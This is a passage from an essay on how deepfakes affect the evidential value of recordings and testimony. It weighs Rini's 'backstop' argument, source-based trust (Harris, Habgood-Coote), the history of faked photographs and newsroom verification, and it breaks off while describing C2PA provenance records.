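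Rini considers the second way, passive regulation, more important. Speakers who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it accurately, even if no recording exists. In May 2017 Trump fired FBI director James Comey, who said it was retaliation for refusing to suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope that there are no 'tapes'" of their conversations, and admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers then believed Comey more, since he knew about Nixon's tapes and had presumably considered that Trump might have made some too.

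Rini limits her claim to testimony about public events. Most people do not expect anyone to record what they say at home, but in a city they know security cameras and strangers' phones are all around them. The claim covers anyone who describes a public event, famous or not, so a passer-by who describes a street fight also has reason to be careful.

### Backstop crises

A backstop crisis occurs when people turn to a recording to settle a dispute and someone plausibly replies that it is a deepfake. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that his enemies had forged the Watergate tape with VoCo, a 2017 technique that lets a user change what a voice says by typing new words. Nobody would have believed this in 1974. She then imagines that a recording appears late in the 2020 election campaign in which Trump seems to collude with Russian agents, and that he calls it a fabrication. Rini does not admire Trump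 and would think the collusion quite possible, but she would seriously doubt the tape because many people would have had a motive to fake it.

Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is reasonable to believe strangers partly because people who mislead others risk their reputations.
2. For public events, much of that risk comes from the chance that someone has a recording.
3. After enough public disputes about possible deepfakes, a speaker can plausibly dismiss any recording, including a genuine one.
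4. Misleading people therefore becomes less risky, and some speakers become less careful.
5. Hearers then have less reason to believe strangers about public events, whether or not anyone recorded them.

The argument does not depend on deepfakes fooling anyone. All five steps would still happen in a country where every viewer spotted every fake but nobody could prove to a hostile audience that a genuine recording was genuine. Evidence that deepfakes rarely persuade people therefore does not weaken the argument, which is its main strength.

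Something close to a backstop crisis has already happened in Gabon. In late 2018 a video appeared of President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke and been out of public view for months. Some opponents said the video was a deepfake and Bongo was dead. Their accusation contributed to a failed coup. Bongo later reappeared, so the video was probably genuine.

A case from Sudan is less favourable to Rini. In July 2023 a recording circulated in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressed controversial views about the 2018 revolution. Ardol tweeted that it was AI-generated and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), only 1.9% of the public reactions it analysed showed both trust in the tweet and belief that someone had used AI. But people were more uncertain about his tweet than about another that contained an actual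 deepfake. If almost nobody believes a denial, it gives other speakers little encouragement to lie, although a guilty speaker may be satisfied with leaving people uncertain.

Even with today's voice cloning, few people would believe Nixon's imaginary excuse that his enemies had made the tape. The tape came from his own machine and he handed it over himself, so a forger would have had to work inside the White House. The imaginary Trump recording is easier to doubt mainly because it "emerges" with no known history. The third step therefore holds for recordings of unknown origin, but not for all recordings.

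### Why Photoshop did not already have this effect

People knew that photographs could mislead long before deepfakes existed. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched for photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians found no sign of faking but refused to certify the pictures. Doyle considered whether the girls had posed cardboard drawings but dismissed the idea, partly because one of them drew fairies so poorly in a test. Sixty years later the women admitted using cardboard drawings. Stalin's retouchers removed three comrades one after another from a 1926 photograph until he stood alone. People went on trusting each other's testimony despite such fakes, but Rini gives four reasons to think deepfakes are worse.

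She suggests that video and audio grip people more than still photographs do, perhaps because they unfold over time as experience does, so people will be more disturbed to learn that recordings are unreliable. This is her weakest reason, because people find feature films gripping without treating them as evidence, and we can infer little from viewers' distress about whether speakers will lie more.

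Her next reason is that machine learning lets a faker respond quickly to a challenge. The Lewandowski footage was convincing because the campaign had in effect dared reporters to produce a video, and nobody thought anyone could fake one overnight, let alone two. Now that fakes are easy to make, the same campaign could dismiss both videos. This reason has grown stronger since 2020. The footage would still be some evidence, since a dishonest reporter would have to explain who filmed it and why a room full of colleagues had not noticed the fraud.

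Rini also expects people to mass-produce fakes, as they do false news stories, and to flood the public with conflicting videos of the same event until viewers give up judging any of them. She allows that the same may happen with still photographs. Image generators have since made it happen, so this is no longer a reason to treat video differently from photographs. It does explain why both are weaker evidence than they were in the Photoshop era.

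Her last reason, which she thinks may be the most important, is that video has been the backstop for photographs. When a photograph in late 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, the journalist Luke Darby remarked that the internet had produced doctored photos before and that a video might clear things up. On this view, Photoshop did little harm because people could still ask for the video, but once video can't be trusted they have nothing further to ask for. Rini told Axios in 2019, "We're falling down one ledge at a time," and she was not sure there was another ledge below. Her article proposed 3D video, which was then still hard to fake, as a further backstop.

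This last reason may explain why people coped with Photoshop, but it cannot explain why they first trusted photographs. Newspapers persuaded readers to trust their photographs in the early twentieth century, when readers rarely had a film of the same event for comparison. Habgood-Coote quotes a different explanation from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says people still trust photography because serious photographers regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. If Lopes is right, people could also keep trusting video after it loses its own backstop, at least when it comes from people who can be punished for manipulating it.

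### Whether recordings kept speakers honest

The argument depends heavily on its second step, which has the least evidence. Rini suspects that people have given much less false testimony since recording became widespread, but she gives no figures. Her examples cannot settle the matter, because in nearly all of them the fear of recordings failed to prevent false testimony. Nixon had installed the recording system himself, yet he lied for months. Trump's campaign knew that the room was full of cameras when it denied the reporter's story.

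When the fear of exposure keeps people honest, there is no scandal to report, so a list of famous exposures is little evidence of how often the fear works. Comey's case comes closest to showing it at work, but it illustrates how observers judged him and doesn't establish why he spoke as he did. An FBI director who accuses a president has many reasons to be accurate.

It is also unclear when the effect would have begun. Rini starts from the first known sound recording, in 1857, and the oldest surviving film, from 1888, and concludes that five generations have lived with the possibility of a recording contradicting them. But passive regulation works only if people expect strangers to be recording them, and those dates are early for that expectation. Hyska, in *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization*, thinks video's role as a backstop became especially notable in the 1960s,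 when cameras became widely available, and peaked in the 2000s with camera phones and social media. Many people alive today learned whom to trust before they expected every bystander to have a camera. If testimony was much less reliable then, they should remember it.

Sorell argues that recordings never had the general role that Rini gives them. In his example, Adam leaves a voicemail saying he is working hard at the office when he is in a bar. He knows the phone is recording his lie, but this hardly restrains him if only a casual acquaintance will hear it. Later a security camera films him walking drunkenly to his car, and the police stop him. He may well admit that he has been drinking, but Sorell thinks the powers of the police and the penalties for drunk driving probably persuade him to do so. On Sorell's view, recordings affect what people say only when the speakers, such as politicians,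 celebrities, suspects or people in a bitter dispute, think someone might use their words against them. Otherwise, recordings serve to corroborate testimony that someone has already disputed, as in criminal trials.

Rini can accept the voicemail, since Adam's evening in a bar is not the kind of public event she has in mind. The drunk driving case is more of a problem for her, because the police could find out that Adam had been drinking without the footage. How much recordings matter depends on how likely a lie is to come out in some other way. Let *d* be the chance that it does, *r* the chance that someone recorded the truth, and *b* the chance that the audience would believe the recording. If these are independent, then

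chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − rb).

Suppose that *r* is 0.5, and that *b* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after several backstop crises. If a lie would probably come out anyway (*d* = 0.8), its chance of exposure falls from 89% to 83%. If only a recording would be likely to expose it (*d* = 0.05), the chance falls from 48% to 19%. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Weaker recordings do the most to encourage lies that are unlikely to be exposed in any other way.

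This is a problem for Rini's restriction to public events, which are the most likely to have other witnesses. Some of her best examples are private conversations. Besides Nixon's, she describes that of Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, who denied in 2018 that he had sexually harassed a reporter during an interview. The reporter had recorded him on her phone. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he could "only hear my voice through my own body", but the public did not believe him and he soon had to resign. Voice cloning would make his denial more plausible today.

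Other witnesses do not always help. About a hundred reporters were around Lewandowski, but the matter was not settled until the videos appeared. The danger is probably greatest for meetings, interviews and phone calls in which one person speaks carefully because another might be recording, and for crowded events that people remember differently.

Sorell also doubts that a backstop crisis could happen as Rini describes. In 1974 most Americans followed a few newspapers and television networks that largely agreed about the facts, so the whole country learned of the tape at once. Americans now get their news from sources that disagree, so a disputed recording might never unsettle enough people at the same time. But a divided audience can also make lying easier, because a politician may need only his own supporters to accept his denial. Sorell could answer that such supporters will accept almost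 any excuse, so being able to blame a deepfake would help the politician little.

He supports this with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Millions of people watched it on live television, which he considers better evidence than a recording, yet senior politicians and millions of Trump's supporters denied it or explained it away. He asks how deepfakes could make things worse if people already don't believe what they saw for themselves. One answer is that the attack also led to criminal charges, and Sorell says that recordings served as corroboration in those cases. Footage that failed to persuade one audience therefore helped another to punish the people in it, and a speaker deciding whether to lie will care more about the audience that can punish him.

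### What else could check speakers

Habgood-Coote reads Rini as thinking that a backstop for testimony must have independent standing, which a recording loses when it becomes just one more thing that somebody says. He suggests in a footnote that people may never have relied on such a backstop, and may instead have checked sources of testimony against one another. If so, it would matter much less if recordings became testimony too. For example, someone who compares what several neighbours, newspapers and officials tell her over the years will notice if one of them often disagrees with the rest and later turns out to be wrong.

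Comparing testimony from several sources works only if the sources are independent. Nixon's aides all agreed that he was innocent because each was relying, directly or indirectly, on Nixon. Someone who compared only their statements would have become more confident of something false. But investigators learned that the tapes existed from testimony, when a former aide, Alexander Butterfield, told a Senate committee in 1973 about the recording system. The case doesn't fit the view that testimony depends on recordings or the view that testimony is enough without them.

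Even if each person could work out whom to believe, people might still not know what others believed. Hyska illustrates this with an imaginary town called Corruptionville, whose residents trust only the mayor. One night the mayor steals public money from the town square. Every resident sees it from a window, and each thinks she alone did. Betty, a resident, films the theft and plays the video at a town meeting. If the town has never heard of deepfakes, the video gives the residents what philosophers call common knowledge. Everyone knows that the mayor is a thief, everyone knows that the others know, and so on without end.

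In a second version, the mayor has been circulating deepfakes for some time, and everyone knows that the others have become wary of video. Each resident saw the theft herself, so she can still tell that Betty's video is genuine. But she can't tell whether her neighbours believe it, since as far as she knows they have only Betty's word. Nobody has come to believe anything false, but the residents are no closer to acting together against the mayor.

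Hyska is mainly concerned with how people organise politically, but the example also bears on Rini's fourth step. A bad reputation hurts a liar most when the people around him know that others have found him out too. If each of them privately disbelieves him but thinks the rest are still loyal, he may lose very little. The example is extreme, since it rules out trust in anyone except the culprit. A newspaper could restore common knowledge by reporting that it had checked the video, if every resident trusted it and knew that the others did too.

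This is a reason to look to institutions for a replacement. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues that better backstops are available and that they are institutional, not digital. In the podcast episode *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) later discussed how law, policy and institutions might respond with less emphasis on technology. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* agrees that a backstop needs legitimate institutions, but warns that they are losing their legitimacy. This matters because a certificate that a file is authentic won't convince people who distrust whoever issued it.

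Rini could reply that this concedes her point, because an institution's verdict is itself testimony. Habgood-Coote notes that, on Rini's view, anyone who responds to deepfakes by ranking the sources of videos has already accepted that video's status has changed. It has changed, but Rini's prediction about speakers depends on how likely liars are to suffer for lying, not on what kind of evidence recordings are. A trusted newspaper or court can raise that likelihood even if its verdicts are only testimony.

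Before recordings appeared in the nineteenth century, people relied on testimony alone. Rini accepts that the norms of that time might be adequate if people could return to them, but she doubts that they can. Nobody alive grew up with those norms, and people might become far too trusting or far too suspicious while relearning them. She also thinks the old norms may not suit a world in which anyone can instantly reach the whole planet, and she fears for witnesses whom the powerful used to disbelieve and who have lately had video to support them. She thinks even someone who believes people always trusted recordings too much should worry about the harm the change could do.

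But testimony in the nineteenth century was often unreliable. Habgood-Coote describes how reporters in the 1880s commonly invented details to add colour to their stories, and how altered pictures were normal in the press. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs that supposedly showed his sitters with spirits, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any more. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'." But by the late 1890s, according to the historian Andie Tucher, journalists had made accuracy part of their professional identity, and "fake" had changed from a neutral term for a technique into an insult. Newspaper photographers followed them, though the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing staged composites in the 1920s.

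This history weakens Rini's claim that speakers need recordings to keep them honest, because the reporters gave up inventing details when few readers could have checked their stories against a recording. It gives less reason to expect norms to change quickly or to reach everyone. The change took more than a decade, and the reporters, unlike anonymous posters, worked for known employers and wanted others to respect their profession.

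## The view that a recording should be judged by its source

A viewer who cannot tell by looking whether a clip is genuine can still ask who is showing it. People routinely do this with written claims, and several philosophers think they should do the same with recordings. A recording's source-based credibility is the weight it gets from who presents it and through which channel, apart from how real it looks. Keith Raymond Harris thinks viewers rely mainly on the person or organisation that presents the recording. Habgood-Coote thinks they rely on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing recordings, and that they will never hear of most of the people involved.

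### Trusting whoever presents the recording

In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris compares viewers to a man in a thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Stroud. The man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions and wonders whether the pictures show real events outside. Viewers are better off because they can sometimes go and look, but nobody can do this for every clip on the evening news. Comparing clips with one another doesn't help much, since a faker can make several that agree.

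Harris borrows his answer from the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who worried that a demon might be producing all his experiences. Since nothing in an experience proves that it is accurate, Descartes looked for a guarantor outside it, and argued that God, being perfect, would not allow such thorough deception. Few philosophers accept the argument, but Harris thinks its structure suits recordings. Trusted sources can guarantee a video's accuracy, though nothing in the video itself can. A clip is powerful evidence if a reputable news organisation broadcasts it, but limited evidence, however realistic it looks, if an anonymous account posts it and no better source backs it. The strength of testimony similarly depends on the speaker's honesty and competence.

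Harris argues that viewers needed to consider a recording's source even before deepfakes. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan coined the term "cheap fakes" for simpler tricks, such as changing a video's speed, filming a lookalike or misdescribing the event it shows. A genuine clip of a street battle does not show which war it comes from, so viewers have always depended on whoever supplied the caption. When Harris wrote, most visual misinformation still consisted of cheap fakes. Judging a clip by its source guards against both cheap fakes and deepfakes, whereas software that looks for traces of AI would miss a false caption on a genuine clip.

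The bribe example shows how much a source can add. When fakes are easy to make, a viewer who initially gave the bribe a 1% chance should move to about 9% after seeing the clip. Suppose she then learns that an established outlet has broadcast it, and that the outlet would run 60% of the genuine clips like this one that it received but only 2% of the fakes. The outlet is 30 times as likely to run the clip if it is genuine, so she multiplies her odds by 30. Odds of 10 to 99 become 300 to 99, a probability of about 75%. An anonymous account that reposts whatever gets attention would be equally likely to post real and fake clips, so seeing the clip there would leave her at about 9%.

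The outlet deserves a factor as large as 30 only if it has checked something that the viewer could not. If its staff just watched the clip and thought it looked real, they would probably do little better than the participants in Xue's experiment, whose verdicts justified a factor of about 1.6. The outlet would also have to become more selective as fakes grew more common. If faking were so easy that the clip alone had a likelihood ratio of 2, the same outlet would raise the viewer's confidence only to about 38%.

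Sources differ so much that an average over all videos is of little use to a viewer. Sorell argues, against Fallis, that deepfakes do not necessarily taint a pool of videos. A flood of fakes from anonymous accounts makes clips from such accounts weaker evidence, but it need not weaken footage shot by a broadcaster's own crews. Fallis also notes that norms constrain the evening news, and that viewers can try to pick out the videos that still carry a lot of information. On this point he is closer to Harris than the title of his article suggests.

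Cavedon-Taylor and Harris disagree about clips whose source the viewer knows nothing about. Cavedon-Taylor holds that people believe photographs by default, and that the source matters only when it gives them a reason to stop, such as learning that the publication prints propaganda. Harris treats a clip from an unknown source as weak evidence from the start. Cavedon-Taylor's default made sense when most clips that reached viewers were genuine, and it may still make sense for clips of cats. Harris's rule is clearly better for a clip of a president ordering a surrender.

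Harris (2021) also claims, in *Video on demand*, that audiences may find a very realistic video unconvincing when it comes from a dubious source, and a poor one compelling when they trust whoever presents it. This tendency protects people only if they trust the right sources. Much of humanity learned of the Moon landing in 1969 from a live broadcast by sources it trusted, but some people decided that the footage was fabricated, perhaps with the help of the film director Stanley Kubrick. People who trust a bad source may also overlook obvious signs of editing, especially if they want to believe what the clip shows. Harris's argument therefore establishes that a careful viewer can go on learning from video, but he doesn't claim that most viewers will.

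Harris argues that a video can leave a viewer with psychological associations even when she rightly disbelieves it. During the 2020 election campaign, for example, Donald Trump shared a transparently edited video of Joe Biden. A viewer who noticed the editing would form no false belief, but she might still associate Biden with whatever the video made him appear to do. Judging sources well does not prevent this, because the effect does not depend on belief.

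### Relying on a practice instead of a person

Philosophers of photography have asked whether a viewer relies only on herself, as in perception, or on one other person, as in testimony. Habgood-Coote thinks these options are too few, because people often rely on a group. Dominic Lopes's view that photographers maintain trust by punishing manipulation draws on this idea. Digital tools made manipulation easy, and newsrooms and forensic laboratories largely gave up film, yet no catastrophe followed. Lopes concluded that neither the difficulty of faking nor the chemistry of film had kept news photographers honest.

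The philosopher Sanford Goldberg supplies the general theory. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, he contrasted believing a speaker with believing a clock. The process that produces a hearer's belief includes the speaker's own thinking, while a clock is a mere mechanism. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg kept the contrast but argued that people who rely on instruments depend on others too. People designed the clock to track the time, built it, and are supposed to keep it running. Shared practices entitle the person who reads it to expect that they have all done their jobs. If the clock is wrong, she can't blame the clock, but she may have a fair complaint against those who made or maintained it.

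Diffuse dependence means relying on a whole social practice to work properly, rather than on one identifiable person. Habgood-Coote argues that we depend on recordings in this way. A viewer who believes a news clip relies on people who designed the camera, filmed the event, edited the footage and decided to broadcast it, under norms that forbid passing off inaccurate deepfakes as real. Her belief is justified if such norms govern the practice effectively, and otherwise it is unjustified even if it happens to be true.

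In a well-known example from Bertrand Russell, someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock because he happens to look at the right moment. Philosophers usually say that his belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge. Goldberg thinks that in some such cases, where people are entitled to expect somebody to check the clocks, a failure to check them can defeat the clock reader's justification, even though he has done nothing wrong and doesn't know about the failure. Likewise, carelessness in an office that a viewer has never heard of could defeat her justification for believing a genuine clip.

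A viewer cannot see into that office, but she can estimate how well the practice works. Goldberg compares this with knowing that people who give directions are usually reliable and that used-car salespeople are not. Someone familiar with a practice can infer that its members probably followed its norms this time. On his account, the viewer therefore needs to ask which practice a clip comes from and how well its members follow its norms.

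Habgood-Coote points out that people already edited videos misleadingly, changed their speed and presented them out of context before deepfakes arrived. He suggests that an imperfect practice can still provide considerable justification unless violations of its norms are catastrophic, and concludes that deepfakes lower the standing of recordings without changing the nature of that standing. But he does not say when violations become catastrophic. The likelihood ratio offers a natural threshold. The practice has failed for a given kind of clip when such a clip would be about as likely to reach the viewer whether or not the event happened. Anonymous clips of a disputed order in wartime may be close to that point, while a broadcaster's footage of a football match is far from it.

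Another of Goldberg's examples involves no instrument. People often reason that if something were true, they would have heard about it by now. Although nobody in particular has told them anything, they are relying on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip to find things out and pass them on in time. An essay in the Illinois Times gives the example of a fan who fears that her team will trade its star player. She can reasonably take the absence of news as a sign that no trade has happened. The same reasoning misled the writer's friend, who denied that extreme poverty in the world had fallen greatly over two decades. It had fallen greatly, but few news outlets had reported it.

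As with the missing reports of the surrender order, the weight of silence depends on how probable it would be if the claim were true. A keen fan would almost certainly have heard of a trade. The friend might easily have missed the news about poverty, say with a probability of 0.7, so not having heard it should have lowered his odds that it was true by less than a third. The reasoning also fails for people who hear from only a few sources. Someone who follows only accounts that share her politics will miss many true reports and be tempted to treat the silence as evidence against them.

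Harris and Habgood-Coote will often advise the viewer to believe the same clips, since she usually learns which norms apply to a clip from who published it. Their advice differs when an outlet with a good record dismisses its picture editors to save money. A viewer who goes by the outlet's record has no reason to change her mind until mistakes appear, while one who goes by the practice has a reason as soon as the editors are dismissed. Harris's remedy is for people to place their trust better, whereas Habgood-Coote wants to change how people make and share recordings, so that viewers need less skill.

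### How photographers came to punish faking

Habgood-Coote uses the history of photography as evidence that a practice can recover from widespread fakery, drawing much of it from Mia Fineman's book on manipulated photographs before Photoshop. Photographers were combining negatives from the 1840s on. Early plates reacted so strongly to blue light that a good exposure of the land spoiled the sky. Many outdoor photographers therefore added a sky from another negative, and some used the same sky repeatedly. Portrait studios hired artists to make clients look better in their pictures. By the 1850s retouched prints hung in exhibitions, sometimes beside the originals, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep the retouched prints out. People objected to manipulation almost from the start, but for decades their objections had little effect.

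Some of the fakes were political. In 1871, after the French army had crushed the Paris Commune, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold a series of pictures of atrocities by its supporters. He photographed empty streets and posed actors, replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards and pasted everything together. The prints carried dates and lists of the people in them. They sold widely, including as postcards, and were politically inflammatory. Nobody knows how many buyers believed them, but a historian in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged events.

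The press also altered and staged images. Until the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated newspapers were hand-drawn copies, which the artists often embellished. When printers learned to reproduce photographs directly, they kept retouching them. Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs to some degree. Film-makers covering the Spanish-American War in 1898 staged cavalry charges and re-created naval battles with toy boats. As late as 1902, a speaker at the Photographers' Association of America said he admired "legitimate faking".

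Tucher describes how news photographers then followed the example of reporters who had given up inventing details. They told the public that the camera recorded mechanically, publicly committed themselves to the truth and used "faker" as an insult for colleagues who altered pictures. After the 1930s, manipulated photographs became less common, although artists, satirists and propagandists went on making them. Digital retouching revived the alarm. In 1985 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything", but photographs continued to serve as evidence for at least the next few decades.

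Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who thinks deepfakes violate the norms so badly that recordings become useless must also be sceptical about recordings in general, because fakes were so common in the past. This does not follow, since a person can consistently hold that readers in 1890 should have doubted the pictures in their newspapers, that readers in 1990 could mostly believe them, and that viewers today are somewhere in between. The history supports the more modest claim that people restored trust in photographs mainly by changing how they behaved, without cameras that made photographs harder to fake.

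Norms against doctoring photographs have sometimes failed. Stalin had political enemies removed from official photographs, and Harris rightly takes this as a reason to doubt pictures from such sources, but not all historical photographs. Norms could not have helped in this case, because the people with the power to punish the retouchers had ordered the retouching. A practice can regulate itself only if independent people can expose violations and survive doing so.

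An honest source can still mislead, as Conan Doyle did when he vouched for the Cottingley fairy photographs. Kodak's technicians, who knew far more about photographs, refused to certify them. Readers who considered each source's competence as well as its honesty would have sided with Kodak.

A practice can also be inaccurate without anyone breaking its rules. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and laboratories set up colour film to reproduce white skin. Printers matched colours to reference cards showing pale women, called "Shirleys" after the first model, and people with dark skin often appeared in artificial shadow. Habgood-Coote counts this as a failure of the norms for designing and operating cameras. No photographer lost a job over it, because photographers punish only the errors they notice and care about.

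### When a fake imitates a trusted outlet

If viewers trust CNN, fakers have a reason to imitate it. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky 2026) gives the example of a TikTok video in which a fabricated CNN anchor introduces fabricated footage. Harris had anticipated the problem in *Video on demand*, which distinguishes a source from a channel. CNN is a source, and its broadcast and website are channels. Fakers can easily copy an anchor's face or a logo, but they cannot easily insert a video into CNN's own broadcast. A viewer who sees apparent CNN footage on TikTok should therefore look for it on CNN's broadcast or website.

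The bribe example shows why it helps to check the outlet's own site. The outlet would run 60% of genuine clips and 2% of fakes. Suppose fakers put its logo on another 18% of fakes. A genuine clip is then only 3 times as likely as a fake to carry the logo, so a viewer who sees the logo on a clip in her feed should raise her probability that the clip is genuine from 9% to about 23%. If she finds the clip on the outlet's own site, where a genuine clip is 30 times as likely to appear as a fake, she can raise it to 75%. If the clip isn't there, that is evidence that it is fake, because someone with genuine footage would have little reason to forge the logo.

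Channels are not perfectly secure. In July 2020 hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent people. Harris concedes that perhaps no security measure can rule this out, but replies that taking over a channel is much harder than making a deepfake, and that companies can make it harder still. This is a good reply, because generators have made it easier to fake footage but not to get into a broadcaster's control room, and an organisation that loses control of one channel can usually say so through another.

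The advice is harder for a viewer to follow than Harris's original idea. A viewer can recognise a familiar anchor without effort, but to check the channel she has to leave the feed and search elsewhere. She also has to do this for clips that already look as if they came from someone she trusts, which are the clips she is least likely to check.

### What newsrooms can find out

Choosing a trustworthy channel helps the audience, but it doesn't help the people who run the channel decide which recordings to trust. Diamantis and colleagues press this point, which Harris had already granted. A broadcaster can rely on footage that its own reporters shot, but it must still decide what to do with footage that strangers send in or post online. Reporters are usually absent when unexpected events, such as explosions and street fights, happen.

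Newsrooms sometimes mistake fake videos for real ones. In late 2025, a long government shutdown in the United States left people who depend on food stamps struggling to feed their families, and fake videos about them spread online. According to a news report reposted in the forum thread *The Concept of Post Fact Society*, Fox News took one of these videos as real and ran an article presenting it as an example of public outrage over food stamp abuse. Fox News later removed the article. A spokeswoman confirmed the removal but did not elaborate.

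One mistake doesn't show how often Fox or any other outlet is wrong, but it does suggest which fake clips editors are likely to miss. If an unnamed person had really lost her temper about food stamps, other outlets might not have reported it, so an editor could infer nothing from their silence. The clip showed nobody recognisable who could have denied it. It also fitted a subject that was already in the news, which is when editors most want a vivid example. An outlet may therefore deserve a factor of 30 for a clip of a cabinet minister but only 2 for a clip of an angry stranger, and a viewer who trusts it equally on both would be misjudging it.

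The removal also bears on Lopes's claim that the profession punishes manipulation. Fox did not stand by the article, so the norm had some force. But Fox had been fooled by the fake and had not made it, so the norm at stake was one of care. An outlet that simply takes a page down also leaves earlier readers with the false belief, and readers who never learn of a mistake cannot lower their trust in the outlet because of it.

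Diamantis and colleagues think this approach fails once fakes are good enough. They use the term "deepest fakes" for fakes that cost nothing to make and match genuine recordings in every respect. Nobody could punish violations of Habgood-Coote's norms without being able to detect them, so the norms would lose their force. Norms for professional photographers also would not bind the ordinary people who appear in court, who may have a lot to gain from a fake and little chance of being caught.

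In his 2023 article, Habgood-Coote could answer that such fakes were hypothetical. He called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and pointed to the fake video of Zelenskyy, whose head sat off-centre on his neck. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* likewise described the fears about deepfakes of politicians as "a damp squib". The answer that such fakes are hypothetical is less convincing now. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, reports that synthetic faces, voices and whole-body performances improved over the year far more than many experts had expected, and that voice cloning has passed an "indistinguishable threshold".

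Some of Habgood-Coote's practical proposals have aged in the same way. He suggested banning forums for deepfakes, taking down open-source tools and removing the money from deepfake pornography, partly because making a good fake still took a lot of skill. Now that it takes little skill, removing a few tools achieves much less. His idea of turning "deepfake" into an insult, as photographers did with "faker", does not depend on the technology. He cites the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 for exposing Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black.

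A better reply to the objection is that a lie about a recording can be detected even when examining the file reveals nothing. The cavalry charges of 1898 were genuine film of men on horses, and no examination of the negative could have shown that they were staged. News photographers still forbid staging, and they can enforce the rule because a person who supplies a recording also makes claims about it. If she says she filmed a bribe in a certain restaurant on a certain night, a reporter can ask the waiter, look up the politician's diary and find out whether she was in the city. These checks don't depend on the quality of the fake. They do take time, while generating clips takes almost none, so a newsroom that keeps its standards will have to leave more clips unused.

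Sanctions can also restrain people whose fakes usually succeed, if they make many. Suppose a photographer has only a 10% chance of being caught each time she submits a fake. After 20 fakes, the chance that she has been caught at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and a single discovery can end her career. A stranger who submits one clip under a false name has only a 10% chance of being caught and no career to lose. Diamantis and colleagues are therefore right that norms would stop working for people in court, most of whom appear there once, but wrong if they mean that norms would also stop working for agencies and staff photographers. They are more hopeful about how courts can manage without such norms.

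### Whether recordings then become testimony

Rini can accept nearly all of this and say that it proves her point, because a clip whose credibility depends on whoever vouches for it is one more piece of testimony. Harris replies that this exaggerates the change, since the possibility of cheap fakes meant that video was never entirely sufficient evidence on its own. Habgood-Coote replies that relying on a practice of recording was never the same as relying on a speaker, so recordings have become less reliable but are still the same kind of evidence.

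Diamantis and colleagues accept that recordings are becoming weaker evidence but deny that this is a disaster. They take the danger of general scepticism about digital media more seriously than Harris does. Harris thinks the viewer's situation is easier than Descartes's, because viewers can check some videos independently. They think it is in one way harder, because nobody has any evidence that Descartes's demon exists, whereas everybody has evidence that deepfakes do. Two perfect fakes can also contradict each other, with nothing in either to show which is false. Diamantis and colleagues propose treating recordings more like testimony. Deepfakes are better compared with simple lies than with Photoshop, the comparison philosophers usually make. False sentences have always been easy to produce and have always looked exactly like true ones, yet people have learned to sort good testimony from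 bad.

The comparison is useful, but it leaves out that a recording from a trusted source still lets viewers interpret the event for themselves. When an outlet reports in words what Prince William said about war and violence, the audience depends on it for everything, including what he meant. When the outlet broadcasts the footage, the audience depends on it only to confirm that this is what the camera recorded. Viewers can then correct a misreport, as his defenders did, and notice things that the outlet missed. Vouching for a file takes less judgement than summarising an event, so an organisation can be reliable about the origin of its footage and careless in its summaries. A recording from a good source is therefore better evidence than the source's word alone, though its value now depends on trusting that source.

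Judging a recording by its source preserves part of the epistemic backstop. People can still use footage from an outlet they trust to correct a politician's claims or another outlet's reports. The footage is much less useful for correcting the outlet that supplies it, or for settling a dispute between people who trust different outlets.

Unknown witnesses lose the most under this view. A bystander who films a police officer beating a man has a genuine clip but no reputation, and many people trust the police by default. On Harris's account, viewers should treat her clip as weak evidence until a better source backs it, and they would be right to, since someone with a fake could tell the same story. Whether the public believes her then depends on whether a newsroom has the time and will to check the clip. Provenance records, which are signed data her phone could attach to the file as she films,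 would help witnesses like her most.

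## The view that technology can make recordings trustworthy again

A bystander who films a police beating needs a way for strangers to check her recording without knowing her. The philosopher Oliver Laas (2023) gives a reason to look for one in technology. He argues that deepfakes do harm by undermining trust in recording technology. While people trusted cameras, they had a right to believe by default what a recording showed. Distrust removes that right and, as Rini also thinks, leaves recordings with a status like that of handmade pictures. Laas considers this explanation more fundamental than its rivals because it also accounts for the observations behind them. In *Käsitsi süvavõltsitud maailm*, Rändi and Laas (2024) describe how people who experience deepfakes come to hold digital recordings to norms like those for handmade pictures.

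If distrust of the technology causes the harm, the obvious remedy is technology that deserves trust. Harris would instead leave cameras as they are and have viewers choose their sources better. Laas thinks trusting technology is more than predicting that it will work, since people feel let down, in a way that matters morally, when it fails. If he is right, showing that the technology is accurate may not be enough to restore the old trust.

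### How a provenance record works

The main technical proposal is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Google, OpenAI and TikTok use it, among others. The standard defines a provenance record, which the coalition calls a Content Credential, for photographs, video, audio and documents. A photograph acquires its record in these steps:

1. The camera takes the picture and computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
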